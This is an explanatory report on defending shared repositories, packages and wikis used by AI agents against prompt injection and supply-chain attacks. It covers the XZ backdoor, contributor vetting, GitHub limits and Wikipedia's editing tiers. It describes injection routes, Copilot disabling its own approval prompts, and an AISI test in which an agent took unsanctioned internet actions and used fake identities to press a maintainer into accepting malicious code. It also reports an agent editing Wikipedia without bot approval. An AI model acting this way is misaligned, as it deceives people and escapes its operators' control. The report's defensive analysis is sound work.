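# Defending shared code and knowledge bases that AI agents use against supply-chain and prompt-injection attacks

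## How attackers reach AI agents through shared code and documents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files or call web services. It chooses each step based on the text in its context. The definition in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that an agent keeps track of its state over many turns and carries out plans towards a goal, whereas a plain language model takes one input and returns one output.

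Much of what agents read and change is shared. Programmers keep code in repositories where outsiders can propose changes, and they download ready-made components from public package registries. Users of agents swap "skills", packaged instructions for a particular kind of task. Companies let agents search document collections that many employees can edit. Anyone who can add to one of these resources may be able to reach every agent and person that relies on it.

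### A question about a repository

For example, a developer on a small project asks an agent why the login page fails on some phones. The project's code is in a public repository on GitHub, a hosting service. The agent lists the files, reads the README that describes the project, and searches the bug reports, which GitHub calls issues. It finds an issue from last week that seems to match, reads it, and writes an answer.

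Strangers may have written much of what an agent reads in a public project. On most such projects, anyone with an account can open an issue, comment on one, or submit a pull request, which is a proposed change that someone on the project reviews before merging. An agent can read the pull request before anyone has approved it. Suppose an issue contains a believable bug report followed by a paragraph that asks any agent reading it to do something unrelated to the bug. If the agent complies, the attacker has carried out a prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. This is an indirect prompt injection because the agent retrieved the text rather than receiving it from the attacker directly.

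The harm depends on what the agent can do. If it can only print an answer, the developer gets a bad answer. But many repositories also run workflows, which are automated jobs that start on events such as a new issue, a pull request or a release. If a project uses an agent in a workflow, perhaps to sort incoming bug reports, a stranger can start the agent by opening an issue, without anyone on the project prompting it. Workflows often hold tokens, which are digital credentials that let anyone who obtains them act on a service, for example by publishing a new version of a package.

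Issues and pull requests are only some of the places where an outsider can leave text for a coding agent. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, add code comments, READMEs, the manifest files that describe a package, and rules files, which tell a coding agent how to behave in a given project. Rules files are the awkward item on that list. Agents treat them as configuration, yet they arrive with the repository, and whoever can change the repository can change them. The weakest attacker in Maloyan and Namiot's scheme can do no more than post content of this sort, and a somewhat stronger one can also publish tools and skills. (Their totals need care. They count 42 attack techniques and 18 defences in the abstract but 31 and 12 in the introduction, and they took their success rates from other people's studies. The map of entry points is useful regardless.)

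An attacker who publishes a tool has already taken a step towards a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or content they trust and install or load. Such attacks are older than AI agents. In 2020 intruders put malicious code into updates of Orion, a network-management program from the company SolarWinds. The breach affected about 18,000 public and private organisations that had simply installed an update from their supplier.

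A prompt injection becomes a supply-chain attack when the agent that follows it can write to something other people install. The agent alters the code or leaks the publishing token, and everyone who installs the next release gets the attacker's version. Something close to this happened to the coding agent Cline in 2026. A supply-chain attack can also lead to prompt injection, because a malicious package or skill brings its own documentation, tool descriptions and settings, which an agent reads when it loads the package. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from five countries warn that tools can send more or less arbitrary instructions back to the model, and that agents tend to pick the tools with the most persuasive descriptions. Maloyan and Namiot have a separate category for attacks that repeat this cycle on their own,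 spreading between repositories through pull requests or from package to package.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The standard comparison for this kind of confusion is SQL injection, an older security problem. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program pastes text from a web form directly into a command, so a visitor who types SQL into the form can get it executed. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the database a command with a placeholder and sending the visitor's text separately as the placeholder's value. The command's structure is already fixed by then, so the visitor's text cannot change it.

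A language model has no such gap. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the stranger's bug report all go into a single sequence of text, which the model continues one fragment at a time. (These fragments are also called tokens, but they are unrelated to credentials.) Developers can mark where the untrusted part begins and ends, and training can teach a model to give that part less weight. But the marks are more text in the same sequence, and training only makes some continuations less likely, so a sentence in a bug report can still steer the model's output. Ruling this out completely also seems undesirable, because a developer who asks an agent to set up a project according to its README is asking it to take instructions from a file that somebody else wrote.

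The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. He objects that detecting injections, training models to prefer instructions over data, and marking data more clearly all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. His argument is based on how current models work, and he hedges it ("very possible", "a good chance"). It does not prove that full mitigation is impossible, and a different architecture might avoid the problem. For anyone building on today's models, it is still safer to assume that prompt injection cannot be fully mitigated.

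In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) says he coined the term prompt injection and named it after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted material. David C agrees that the two look alike but worries that developers who know SQL injection well will expect a similar fix. He points out that researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made it rare.

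David C would rather have developers think of a "confused deputy", an older term for a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so designers should assume the trick will sometimes work and ask what it would achieve. The worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

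### What a successful injection can reach

The oldest answer to a confused deputy is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. The six agencies describe an invented company that ignores this principle when it uses an agent for procurement. To save trouble, the company gives the agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's access, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. The attacker's actions appear in the logs as a trusted agent's, so the company detects the attack late. The agencies also warn against tokens that never change or that several agents share, because an attacker who steals one can impersonate the agent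 and bypass the model's safeguards.

David C passes on a stricter rule for agents that read other people's text: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. In the repository example, an agent that opens a stranger's issue may do only what the stranger could do. It may comment and propose a change, but it may not merge the change, read the project's secrets or publish a release. A maintainer who hoped the agent would fix reported bugs overnight would instead get draft fixes to review in the morning, which is a real loss, though perhaps a small one.

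Under Willison's test for data theft, an agent is vulnerable when it has access to private data, takes in content that an attacker could have written, and can send data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. The third is the easiest to overlook because data can leave in so many ways. A web request can carry stolen data, and so can the address of an image the agent loads or a link it gives the user to click. Willison describes a single GitHub integration that met all three conditions, since it could read public issues and private repositories and could open pull requests that exposed the private material. In a later case that Willison collected, the security firm PromptArmor showed that a doctored integration guide on the web could lead the model in Antigravity, Google's coding environment, to gather credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out through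 a browser.

Willison lists more than a dozen products with such vulnerabilities, which vendors have mostly fixed by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. This works when one company controls the whole product, but it does little for users who connect tools from several sources through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to language models. Those users can create the dangerous combination themselves without noticing.

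The test is incomplete for shared resources, because an agent with no secrets and no access to the open web can still do a lot of harm if it can merge a pull request or edit a document that other agents consult. Write access to a codebase or knowledge base therefore needs at least as much attention as the ability to send data out.

### Structural controls, filters and monitoring

Before an agent in a workflow reads the issue with the planted paragraph, the project could run the text through a filter, which is a classifier or rule that judges content or actions and blocks those that look malicious. It could instead leave the text alone and make sure that the job holds no publishing token. This would be a structural control, a limit that ordinary software enforces on who may write or on what an agent can reach or do, whatever the model decides. Or the project could rely on monitoring, which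 means watching published material or the agent's behaviour for signs of an attack, so that somebody notices an unplanned release and withdraws it.

David C writes that design should focus more on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do than on keeping malicious content away from the model. He grants that marking external text as data makes injection harder, but he distrusts lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can keep rewording a request. Willison is harsher about commercial filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a figure he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 14 times is more likely than not to succeed, and opening 14 issues takes almost no effort. Attackers can also design attempts with knowledge of the defence, and filters with excellent published scores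 have done badly against these adaptive attacks.

Monitoring can reveal an injection attempt early because, as David C notes, an attacker usually has to refine an injection before it works. The failed tool calls along the way can expose the attempt if someone keeps the logs and reads them. The NCSC's guidance on agents, as summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, combines monitoring of tools and workflows with a plan for when an agent fails or gets out of control. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has also warned that detection after the fact will not be enough on its own. He was responding to AI models that took unsanctioned actions on the open internet during evaluations, but the warning also applies to a malicious package, which may have run on many machines before anyone raises the alarm.

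Some of the measures that open projects already use combine structural controls with judgement. The clearest structural control is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, network addresses and credentials a program can reach. Trust tiers are also structural. They are levels of standing that fix what an account, file or source is allowed to do or influence, and software applies them without examining the content of an edit. But somebody has to decide who gets which level. This is contributor vetting, which uses identity, record or endorsement to decide who may submit or approve changes, and its judgements about people can be wrong. A review gate also combines the two. Software reliably holds a change back until it is approved, but the approval is only as good as the reviewer. When the reviewer is a language model, the gate depends on a filter that takes the attacker's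 text as input.

Structural controls also fail when the agent can change them. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that normally asked the user before running a tool. Copilot could edit its own settings, including the one that disabled these questions, so an injected instruction could make it turn them off and then run tools without asking. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025 by requiring the user to take an explicit step before the questions stop.

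No single measure covers every route. Chu divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to governance, and argues in the form of a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Real attacks often cross layers, which gives defenders more than one chance to catch them. But Chu's point holds in the simplest cases. A filter on incoming issues will not detect an attacker who publishes a package with a stolen token, and a package registry's checks, however careful, will not catch a false paragraph in a company's handbook.

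Official advice has moved towards structural controls. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the NCSC urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for autonomous agents. The six agencies go further and would confine agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that can publish software. All of these controls have drawbacks, which such advice rarely covers. Gates make contributors wait, sandboxes break tasks that need the network, filters block honest work, and monitoring needs people who know what normal activity looks like. Researchers measure part of this trade-off with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that still succeed with the defence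 in place. An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero but also zero utility, so each control needs testing to find out which attacks it stops and how much useful work it prevents.

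## The XZ Utils backdoor and the vetting of contributors

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that most Linux systems include. In 2021 its only maintainer was Lasse Collin, an unpaid volunteer. Over the next two and a half years, an attacker using the name Jia Tan won his trust, became his co-maintainer and put a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's machines, into two releases. As far as anyone knows, AI played no part. But Tan got past most of the checks that open projects use to decide whom to trust, and would have got past most of the vetting schemes adopted since.

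### Two years of useful patches

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the campaign from the project's emails and change history. On 29 October 2021, Tan sent a first patch to the mailing list, adding a settings file for text editors. A month later Tan sent a fix for a build problem, followed by other patches. Cox reviewed these patches after the backdoor had been discovered and still found them harmless.

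In April 2022 someone signing as Jigar Kumar began to complain that one of Tan's patches had not been accepted, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for his slowness, said his resources were too limited and suggested that Tan might take on a bigger role. In June both pressed harder. Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that XZ was an "unpaid hobby project". Ens sympathised and proposed that Collin hand over one of the two versions. By 29 June Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

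The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the email addresses behind this pressure had never appeared anywhere else online, even in data from breaches. Cox thinks they were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Tan more control.

Tan's access grew in stages. Tan joined the project's organisation on GitHub in October 2022, and in November Collin set up an address for bug reports that reached them both. By 30 December Tan had commit access, the right to change the repository directly. Tan first built a release in March 2023, and two days later arranged for OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service, to send its findings on XZ to Tan.

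### The backdoored releases

Part of the groundwork for the backdoor looked like an optimisation. In June 2023 a contributor called Hans Jansen sent two patches that let the library pick the fastest checksum routine when a program starts. Collin accepted them and reworked the final version. The backdoor later used the same mechanism to alter a program before the usual protections took effect. Cox acknowledges that the change could have been innocent. But Jansen had no other presence online, and came back in March 2024 only to urge Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, to adopt the backdoored version.

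Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024, hidden in files for testing the decompressor. A compression library needs such files, and long before Tan arrived, XZ's documentation explained that many of them had been made by hand, byte by byte, and had no more readable source. A reviewer who opened one would therefore have expected to see meaningless bytes. Tan released version 5.6.0 the next day. On affected systems, the backdoor ran inside the server for SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote machine, and let the attacker run commands without logging in.

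Tan soon had to hurry, because on 29 February a developer proposed a change to systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, that would probably have defeated the attack by keeping XZ's code out of the SSH server. The systemd project merged the change on 5 March. Meanwhile, memory errors had begun to appear in Red Hat's distributions, in the part of the library where the backdoor started. Tan published a misleading fix on 8 March, altered the backdoor files the next day and released version 5.6.1.

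Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because it slowed SSH logins. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), describes logins that used too much processor time on a development version of Debian, and warnings from Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors. A failed login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, first suspected Debian's packaging, then traced the fault to XZ itself. He warned Debian privately on 28 March 2024 and the public on 29 March, 34 days after the release of 5.6.0. Few distributions had adopted the bad versions by then, and most of those had done so only in pre-release systems. Had the backdoor been faster, it might well have reached stable releases before anyone found it.

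### Which checks the attacker passed

Collin gave Tan access based on more than a year of good work, which is how most open projects choose maintainers. Such a record is evidence of skill and reliability but very little evidence of intent, because an honest contributor and a patient attacker would send the same patches. The attacker also decides how long to build the record, and a year of good behaviour is little effort for someone who expects it to lead to access to a large share of the world's servers.

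Review of the source code failed for a different reason. Linux distributions often build software from an archive that the maintainer publishes with each release, and the archive normally contains generated build files that the repository lacks. Tan's archives included a doctored copy of one such file, a script that activated the backdoor during the build. Freund found that this script existed only in the archives. Someone who read every change in the repository would have seen the odd test files but not the script that used them. An extra build file in the archive would not have looked suspicious.

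Tan could also influence some of the automated checks. OSS-Fuzz was already sending its reports to Tan, who switched off the checksum mechanism in its test builds in July 2023, saying it clashed with another tool. Cox thinks this may have been innocent. Valgrind flagged a problem, but Tan gave a false explanation that people accepted for three weeks.

After the backdoor was discovered, Arch Linux began to build XZ from the repository instead of the archive, and the operating system Haiku switched to source snapshots that GitHub generates. These changes make the code that users run match the code that people review, without anyone having to judge a contributor's character. Had XZ been built this way from the start, the hidden code in the test files would still have been there, but nothing would have activated it.

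### Vouching for newcomers

In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the Ghostty terminal and several widely used infrastructure tools, released a vetting system called Vouch. He argued that AI had removed the natural barrier to entry that let open projects trust people by default. Under Vouch, nobody can contribute to a project until someone the project trusts has vouched for them. Project members vouch by commenting on an issue or discussion, or from the command line, and can also "denounce" a user, which blocks them. Each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds. Willison (2026) presents Vouch as an answer to worthless AI-generated pull requests, which are a different problem from a hostile maintainer.

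Vouch would hardly have slowed Tan. A newcomer with four accepted patches and a grateful maintainer would easily get a vouch, and Collin was already planning to give Tan much more than that. If the project had applied the rule only to code, it would not have affected Kumar and Ens, who submitted none and only needed people to believe them. Jansen would have needed a vouch, but by 2023 Tan could have supplied one.

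A later version of Vouch lets a project narrow that last opening. Hashimoto's release notes as mitchellh describe an optional second list, of people who may vouch for others, which a project can use instead of GitHub's permissions. If only Collin had been on that list, Jansen would have had to convince him to vouch for him. The release also lets the software propose changes to the list of vouched users as pull requests, which gives someone a chance to object.

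Sharing these lists between projects is riskier. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, projects can combine their lists and check whether someone else already trusts a contributor. *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files* describes a crawler by the developer rosslazer that collects the public lists and scores each user, giving more weight to vouches from popular projects. rosslazer planned to use these scores to approve contributors automatically. That would save maintainers a lot of work, but a single mistaken vouch would then get a contributor approved in many projects at once. In the XZ case, one maintainer's trust nearly carried over to another project without any automation. On 20 March 2024, Collin proposed to the Linux kernel's developers that Tan be listed beside him as a maintainer of the kernel's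 XZ code. Cox sees no sign of bad faith on Collin's part, but the position could have helped Tan get changes into the kernel.

### GitHub's limits on strangers

GitHub has added its own controls, which mostly depend on whether a user has write access to a repository. Since February 2026, projects have been able to turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, meaning users with write access (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June, GitHub added a milder option, a cap on how many pull requests a user without write access can have open at once (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Drafts do not count towards the cap, and maintainers can exempt people they trust without giving them write access. Two weeks later, GitHub let projects limit issue creation to collaborators as well (GitHub, *Restrict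 issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026). It then let organisations apply one pull request cap to all their repositories (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

Projects can set the cap loosely. The developers of GRASS, an open-source mapping program, chose 20 from a permitted range of 1 to 1,000. Choinière (2026) explains in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* that he picked a number high enough not to bother existing collaborators. He exempted nobody, so that the cap would still help if someone hijacked a regular contributor's account.

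These settings would have made little difference in the XZ case. Tan's early patches went to a mailing list, which GitHub's settings do not cover, and Cox's timeline shows no flood of them. A collaborators-only policy that also covered the mailing list would have kept Tan out in 2021, but it would have excluded every other potential helper too. After December 2022, Tan had write access, so the limits would not have applied.

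GitHub also plans to exempt some contributors automatically. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* mentions an earlier merged pull request, account age and organisation membership as possible signals. Tan could have had all three by the end of October 2022. They are good signals for separating regular contributors from spam accounts, but an attacker with time can acquire all of them.

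### Identity checks and second approvers

If Collin had demanded proof of identity before giving anyone maintainer rights, the attacker would have needed a real person, or a convincing forgery, behind the name Jia Tan. That would stop many criminals, but a state intelligence service could presumably produce the documents. Some researchers suspect that such a service was behind Tan, though nobody has publicly established who Tan was. Identity checks also burden honest people, since many programmers contribute under pseudonyms and some have good reasons to.

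A simpler check, searching for the email addresses used to press Collin to step aside, might have helped more. He would have found almost nothing about them and might have given the complaints less weight. Projects tend to vet people who submit code but take everyone else's opinions at face value.

Two-person approval addresses a weakness that the schemes above do not. The Intercept (2024) points out that Tan, as co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval. A two-person rule requires review of maintainers' own changes too, so Tan would have had to show Collin the test files and explain them.

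Some evidence suggests that Collin might not have refused. He had already reviewed and reworked Jansen's patches. On 28 February 2024, a small typo added to the project's build script disabled its support for Landlock, a Linux sandboxing feature. The change history lists Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks Collin probably missed the typo in a change by Tan. The test files would have been even harder to judge, because everyone expected them to be unreadable. A rule that covered only changes to the repository would also have missed the doctored build file. The rule would have had to cover the release archive too, preferably by having the second person rebuild the archive and compare the result with the one being released.

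The rule needs a second person who is independent of the first. XZ had no such person, because one of its two maintainers was the attacker and the other was exhausted. An attacker who controls several accounts can also try to use one to approve changes submitted from another. Since 2021, GitHub has let projects accept approvals only from users they have explicitly given access, a feature it introduced because of spam (GitHub, 2021). This excludes a stranger's second account, but an account that has earned access the way Tan did would still count.

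### When contributions become cheap

The effort of writing a useful patch used to screen contributors. As GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* recounts, people contributing by mailing list had to learn a project's customs, format the patch correctly and argue for it. A language model can now produce a plausible pull request in seconds, but a person still needs about as long as before to review one. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for security reports after a surge of AI-generated submissions that each took hours to check.

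GitHub reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month across the site in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by June 2026. This count excludes rejected pull requests, so it reflects the growth in activity better than the growth in junk. In GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month*, a maintainer asks how much time to put into reviewing something that its sender put no time into. Most senders mean well, but the security risk is that a tired reviewer with a long queue is easier to fool, and Collin was already in that position before this increase began.

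AI can also make the deception easier. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an agent in one of its tests had tried to persuade a real maintainer to accept malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a security challenge on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in a single run.

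In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public project on GitHub. It researched the maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which describes a second account that posed as an independent person and endorsed the code. The agent timed the endorsement to look uncoordinated. It also planned to plant instructions for other people's coding agents, so the attempt combined a supply-chain attack with prompt injection. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a sandbox, and a user warned publicly that it was malware. The maintainer refused to approve it.

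The episode clearly resembles what Kumar and Ens did, though it lasted less than 35 hours, while the XZ campaign took more than two years. It was also much clumsier. The agent seems to have picked the project because it wrongly believed the project was connected to the test.

These numbers do not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved unsanctioned actions, but most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe it could not solve the task within the rules, although it also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI cannot say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and the missing filters. However, an attacker could create similar conditions on purpose, at least with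 a model whose filters they could remove.

Vetting works better here than it does against Tan. Under Vouch, a new account that nobody had vouched for could not have contributed the change. A collaborators-only policy would have had the same effect. GitHub's review limits would have prevented the second account from formally approving the change, though it could still have posted supportive comments. A cap on open pull requests would not have helped, since the agent needed only one. AISI concludes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier behind it. Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that security specialists responded by warning about approval processes that rely on one person's judgement.

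### What vetting costs newcomers

The usual objection to vetting contributors is that it shuts out honest newcomers. Maintainers start out as newcomers, and people who need someone to vouch for them before they can contribute have no work to show that person. GitHub acknowledges that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith, and has made its controls optional for that reason. It also acknowledges that the effort required to contribute in the mailing-list era kept people out.

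Maintainers reply that an overwhelmed project is not open to newcomers either. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an agent project, told GitHub that the cap had made his team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a package manager, said it let the project keep taking outside contributions at a level its maintainers could handle. GitHub chose these comments for a post promoting the feature, and neither includes a count of newcomers who gave up. Still, the argument is plausible for a cap, because first-time contributors can still send a pull request. It is weaker for a vouching rule or a collaborators-only policy. Ghostty softens its rule by asking people to discuss a change before they submit code, which gives newcomers some way to become known.

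The XZ case makes the objection stronger than the maintainers acknowledged in their replies. Collin was vulnerable because he needed help and only one person seemed to be offering it. An honest second contributor might have taken over some of the work, or asked what the new test files were for. A project that excludes strangers can be left without an independent second approver, so a small project probably does better with a low cap and a required second review than by excluding them. How many newcomers each kind of restriction drives away is an empirical question, and Wikipedia, which has restricted editing for much longer, has measured some of the harm.

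## Wikipedia's editing tiers and review before publication

Anyone can change most articles on the English Wikipedia without an account, and readers see the change at once. This works mainly because the software keeps every earlier version of a page, so any editor who spots a bad edit can restore the version before it. For pages that attract too many bad edits to manage this way, Wikipedia uses trust tiers, which depend mostly on an account's age and number of edits.

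### From new account to administrator

An account becomes autoconfirmed when it is more than four days old and has made ten edits, according to Wikipedia's user access levels page. It becomes extended-confirmed after 30 days and 500 edits, and the software grants both levels automatically. In May 2025, an editor proposed raising the 30-day requirement to 90 days in the Wikipedia discussion *Extended confirmed definition* (2025), but Wikipedia's rough guide to extended confirmed protection still listed 30 days and 500 edits in March 2026.

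People decide who gets rights above that level. Editors who want to approve other people's pending edits or run a bot must request the right and show that they need it. Administrators, who can protect pages and block accounts, get their powers only after a discussion among other editors.

An account's level starts to matter when an administrator protects a page. Wikipedia's protection policy and Wikipedia's requests for page protection describe several kinds of protection, of which four limit ordinary editing:

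| Protection | Who can edit | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pending changes | Everyone, but edits from unregistered and unconfirmed users wait for a reviewer | Vandalism on a page that people rarely edit |
| Semi-protection | Autoconfirmed accounts and above | Vandalism by unregistered and new users |
| Extended confirmed protection | Accounts with 30 days and 500 edits, and above | Disruption that semi-protection did not stop |
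| Full protection | Administrators | Edit wars, and templates that many pages use |

In May 2025, semi-protection covered about 64,800 pages, of which 18,100 were articles. Administrators normally protect a page only after trouble starts, because Wikipedia's editors think protecting pages in advance goes against the site's openness.

### One edit to a protected page

Suppose someone registers an account today to change the download address in an article about a popular program. If the article is under pending changes, the newcomer can save the edit, but most readers keep seeing the last accepted version until a reviewer approves the new one. If the article is semi-protected, the software blocks the edit. The newcomer can then ask an established editor to make the change, or wait four days and make ten edits elsewhere. Extended confirmed protection raises the requirement to a month and 500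 edits. Under full protection, the newcomer's only practical option is to request the change.

An attacker who corrected ten typos and waited less than a week could then edit a page under pending changes, and the edits would normally go live without review. Reaching 500 edits in 30 days takes about 17 a day. The software counts edits without judging whether they required any skill, so a language model could produce 500 small corrections for very little money. Jia Tan had to write working code for more than a year to earn comparable trust in XZ Utils.

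The attacker could also prepare several accounts. Some trusted volunteers can look up accounts' IP addresses to check whether one person controls them. Authorised users can also look up the addresses behind the temporary accounts of people who edit without logging in during investigations, according to Open Terms Archive's *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*. An attacker can avoid this check by sending each account's traffic through a different household's internet connection.

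Reviewers might not catch the new download address either, since they look mainly for vandalism and obvious errors. But the edit would stay in the article's public history as plain text, unlike the code in XZ's test files, and anyone could compare the address with the program's real site.

### What the restrictions cost newcomers

Several other language editions go further than English Wikipedia and hold edits from untrusted users for review across many articles. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 of them, including German, Russian and Arabic. They compared the 12 months before each edition introduced the system with the 12 months after, allowing for each edition's trend. They measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each edition's monthly figures normally vary, because the editions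 differ greatly in size.

The number of publicly visible bad edits fell by about 1.8 standard deviations among people without accounts, by nearly as much among people making their first edit with an account, and by 1.3 across all editors. These effects are large, but Tran and colleagues counted an edit as bad only if someone later reverted it. A false claim that a reviewer accepted and nobody noticed would count as good, so the result is weak evidence about careful attackers.

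The system drove people away much less than critics had feared. Total edits did not fall by a statistically significant amount, though edits from people without accounts fell by about 0.6 standard deviations. Tran and colleagues treat this second drop as not significant after correcting for multiple tests, although their reported p-value of 0.003 is below the corrected threshold of 0.00625. They also used records of almost two million editors to check whether newcomers came back within 60 days of their first edits. For people with accounts whose first edit never appeared in public, they estimated a return rate of 67% before the change and about 2% less after it. The quality of newcomers' edits hardly changed, so review did not seem to teach people to write better edits.

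These averages combine language editions with very different waits. German Wikipedia had 19,994 people who could review edits, and the median wait for someone without an account was two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days. The study could reliably detect only fairly large changes, of about 0.4 standard deviations or more in the monthly figures, so it may have missed some smaller harm. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, stopped introducing the review system to new editions in 2017 because of technical problems and the staff time it needed.

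Requiring an account seems to deter more good edits. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis on Wikia, a commercial host now called Fandom, that had let anyone edit and then suddenly required people to log in. They compared activity in the eight weeks before and after the change and modelled each wiki's trend. In a typical wiki, edits that someone later reverted fell from 44 a week to 10. But edits that nobody reverted also fell, from 617 to 409, so the wiki lost about six apparently good edits for every bad one it avoided.

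Surprisingly, people who already had accounts also contributed less, although the change did not affect them directly. Hill and Shaw think strangers' edits, even poor ones, prompt regular contributors to improve a page. If so, a project that excludes outsiders also loses some of the work its members would have done in response.

There was no control group, and the wikis' administrators had requested or agreed to the change, so something else about those wikis might explain part of the loss. Results also varied a lot, and the number of unreverted edits rose in 50 of the 136 wikis. These figures shouldn't be compared directly with Tran's, which come from different sites and use different units. Still, people probably mind a delay less than a refusal, and a project that can find enough reviewers should probably try holding strangers' edits for review before it stops them from editing.

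Hill and Shaw advise most communities to keep letting people edit without registering, except where each bad edit does enormous damage. That was not true of the wikis they studied, many of which covered games and television shows. It could easily be true of a page that an agent consults before it runs a command.

### Rules for AI text and for agents

English Wikipedia first dealt with AI mainly as a problem of bad writing. On 24 November 2025, editors adopted a guideline that advised against using language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). Another rule lets editors strike out or hide discussion comments that a model has obviously written (reproduced in carwilb, *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*).

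On 20 March 2026, editors voted 40 to 2 for a broader ban on using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). They may also use a model to translate an article if they know the original language well enough to check the result. *«Με ανέκριναν!»* (ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, 2026) reports that reviewers should not penalise someone merely for writing like a model. This protects honest editors but makes the ban hard to enforce against anyone who edits the output carefully.

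Wikipedia's much older bot policy also applies to agents. It requires automated editors to be harmless, useful and approved, to use separate accounts and to have responsible operators. Volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group supervise the process.

In early March 2026 an agent with the username TomWikiAssist ignored this procedure and wrote several new articles, including one on a method for training AI models. Volunteers who check new pages recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. The agent then disclosed what it was. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that it also admitted it had not applied for approval as a bot, and that an administrator blocked it. The block came before the vote on the new ban, although some coverage presented it as the ban's first use.

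One editor tried a more direct method, which was in effect a prompt injection used for defence. The editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, the model behind the agent, and the agent stopped. When another editor tried the same string about a week later, it had no effect. A search of the agent's public code suggested that its operator had changed the software in between. The block on the agent still held because Wikipedia's own software enforced it.

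After the block, the agent complained on a blog about its treatment. Gizmodo noted that the operator later admitted he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, so the posts are poor evidence of what the agent would have done unprompted.

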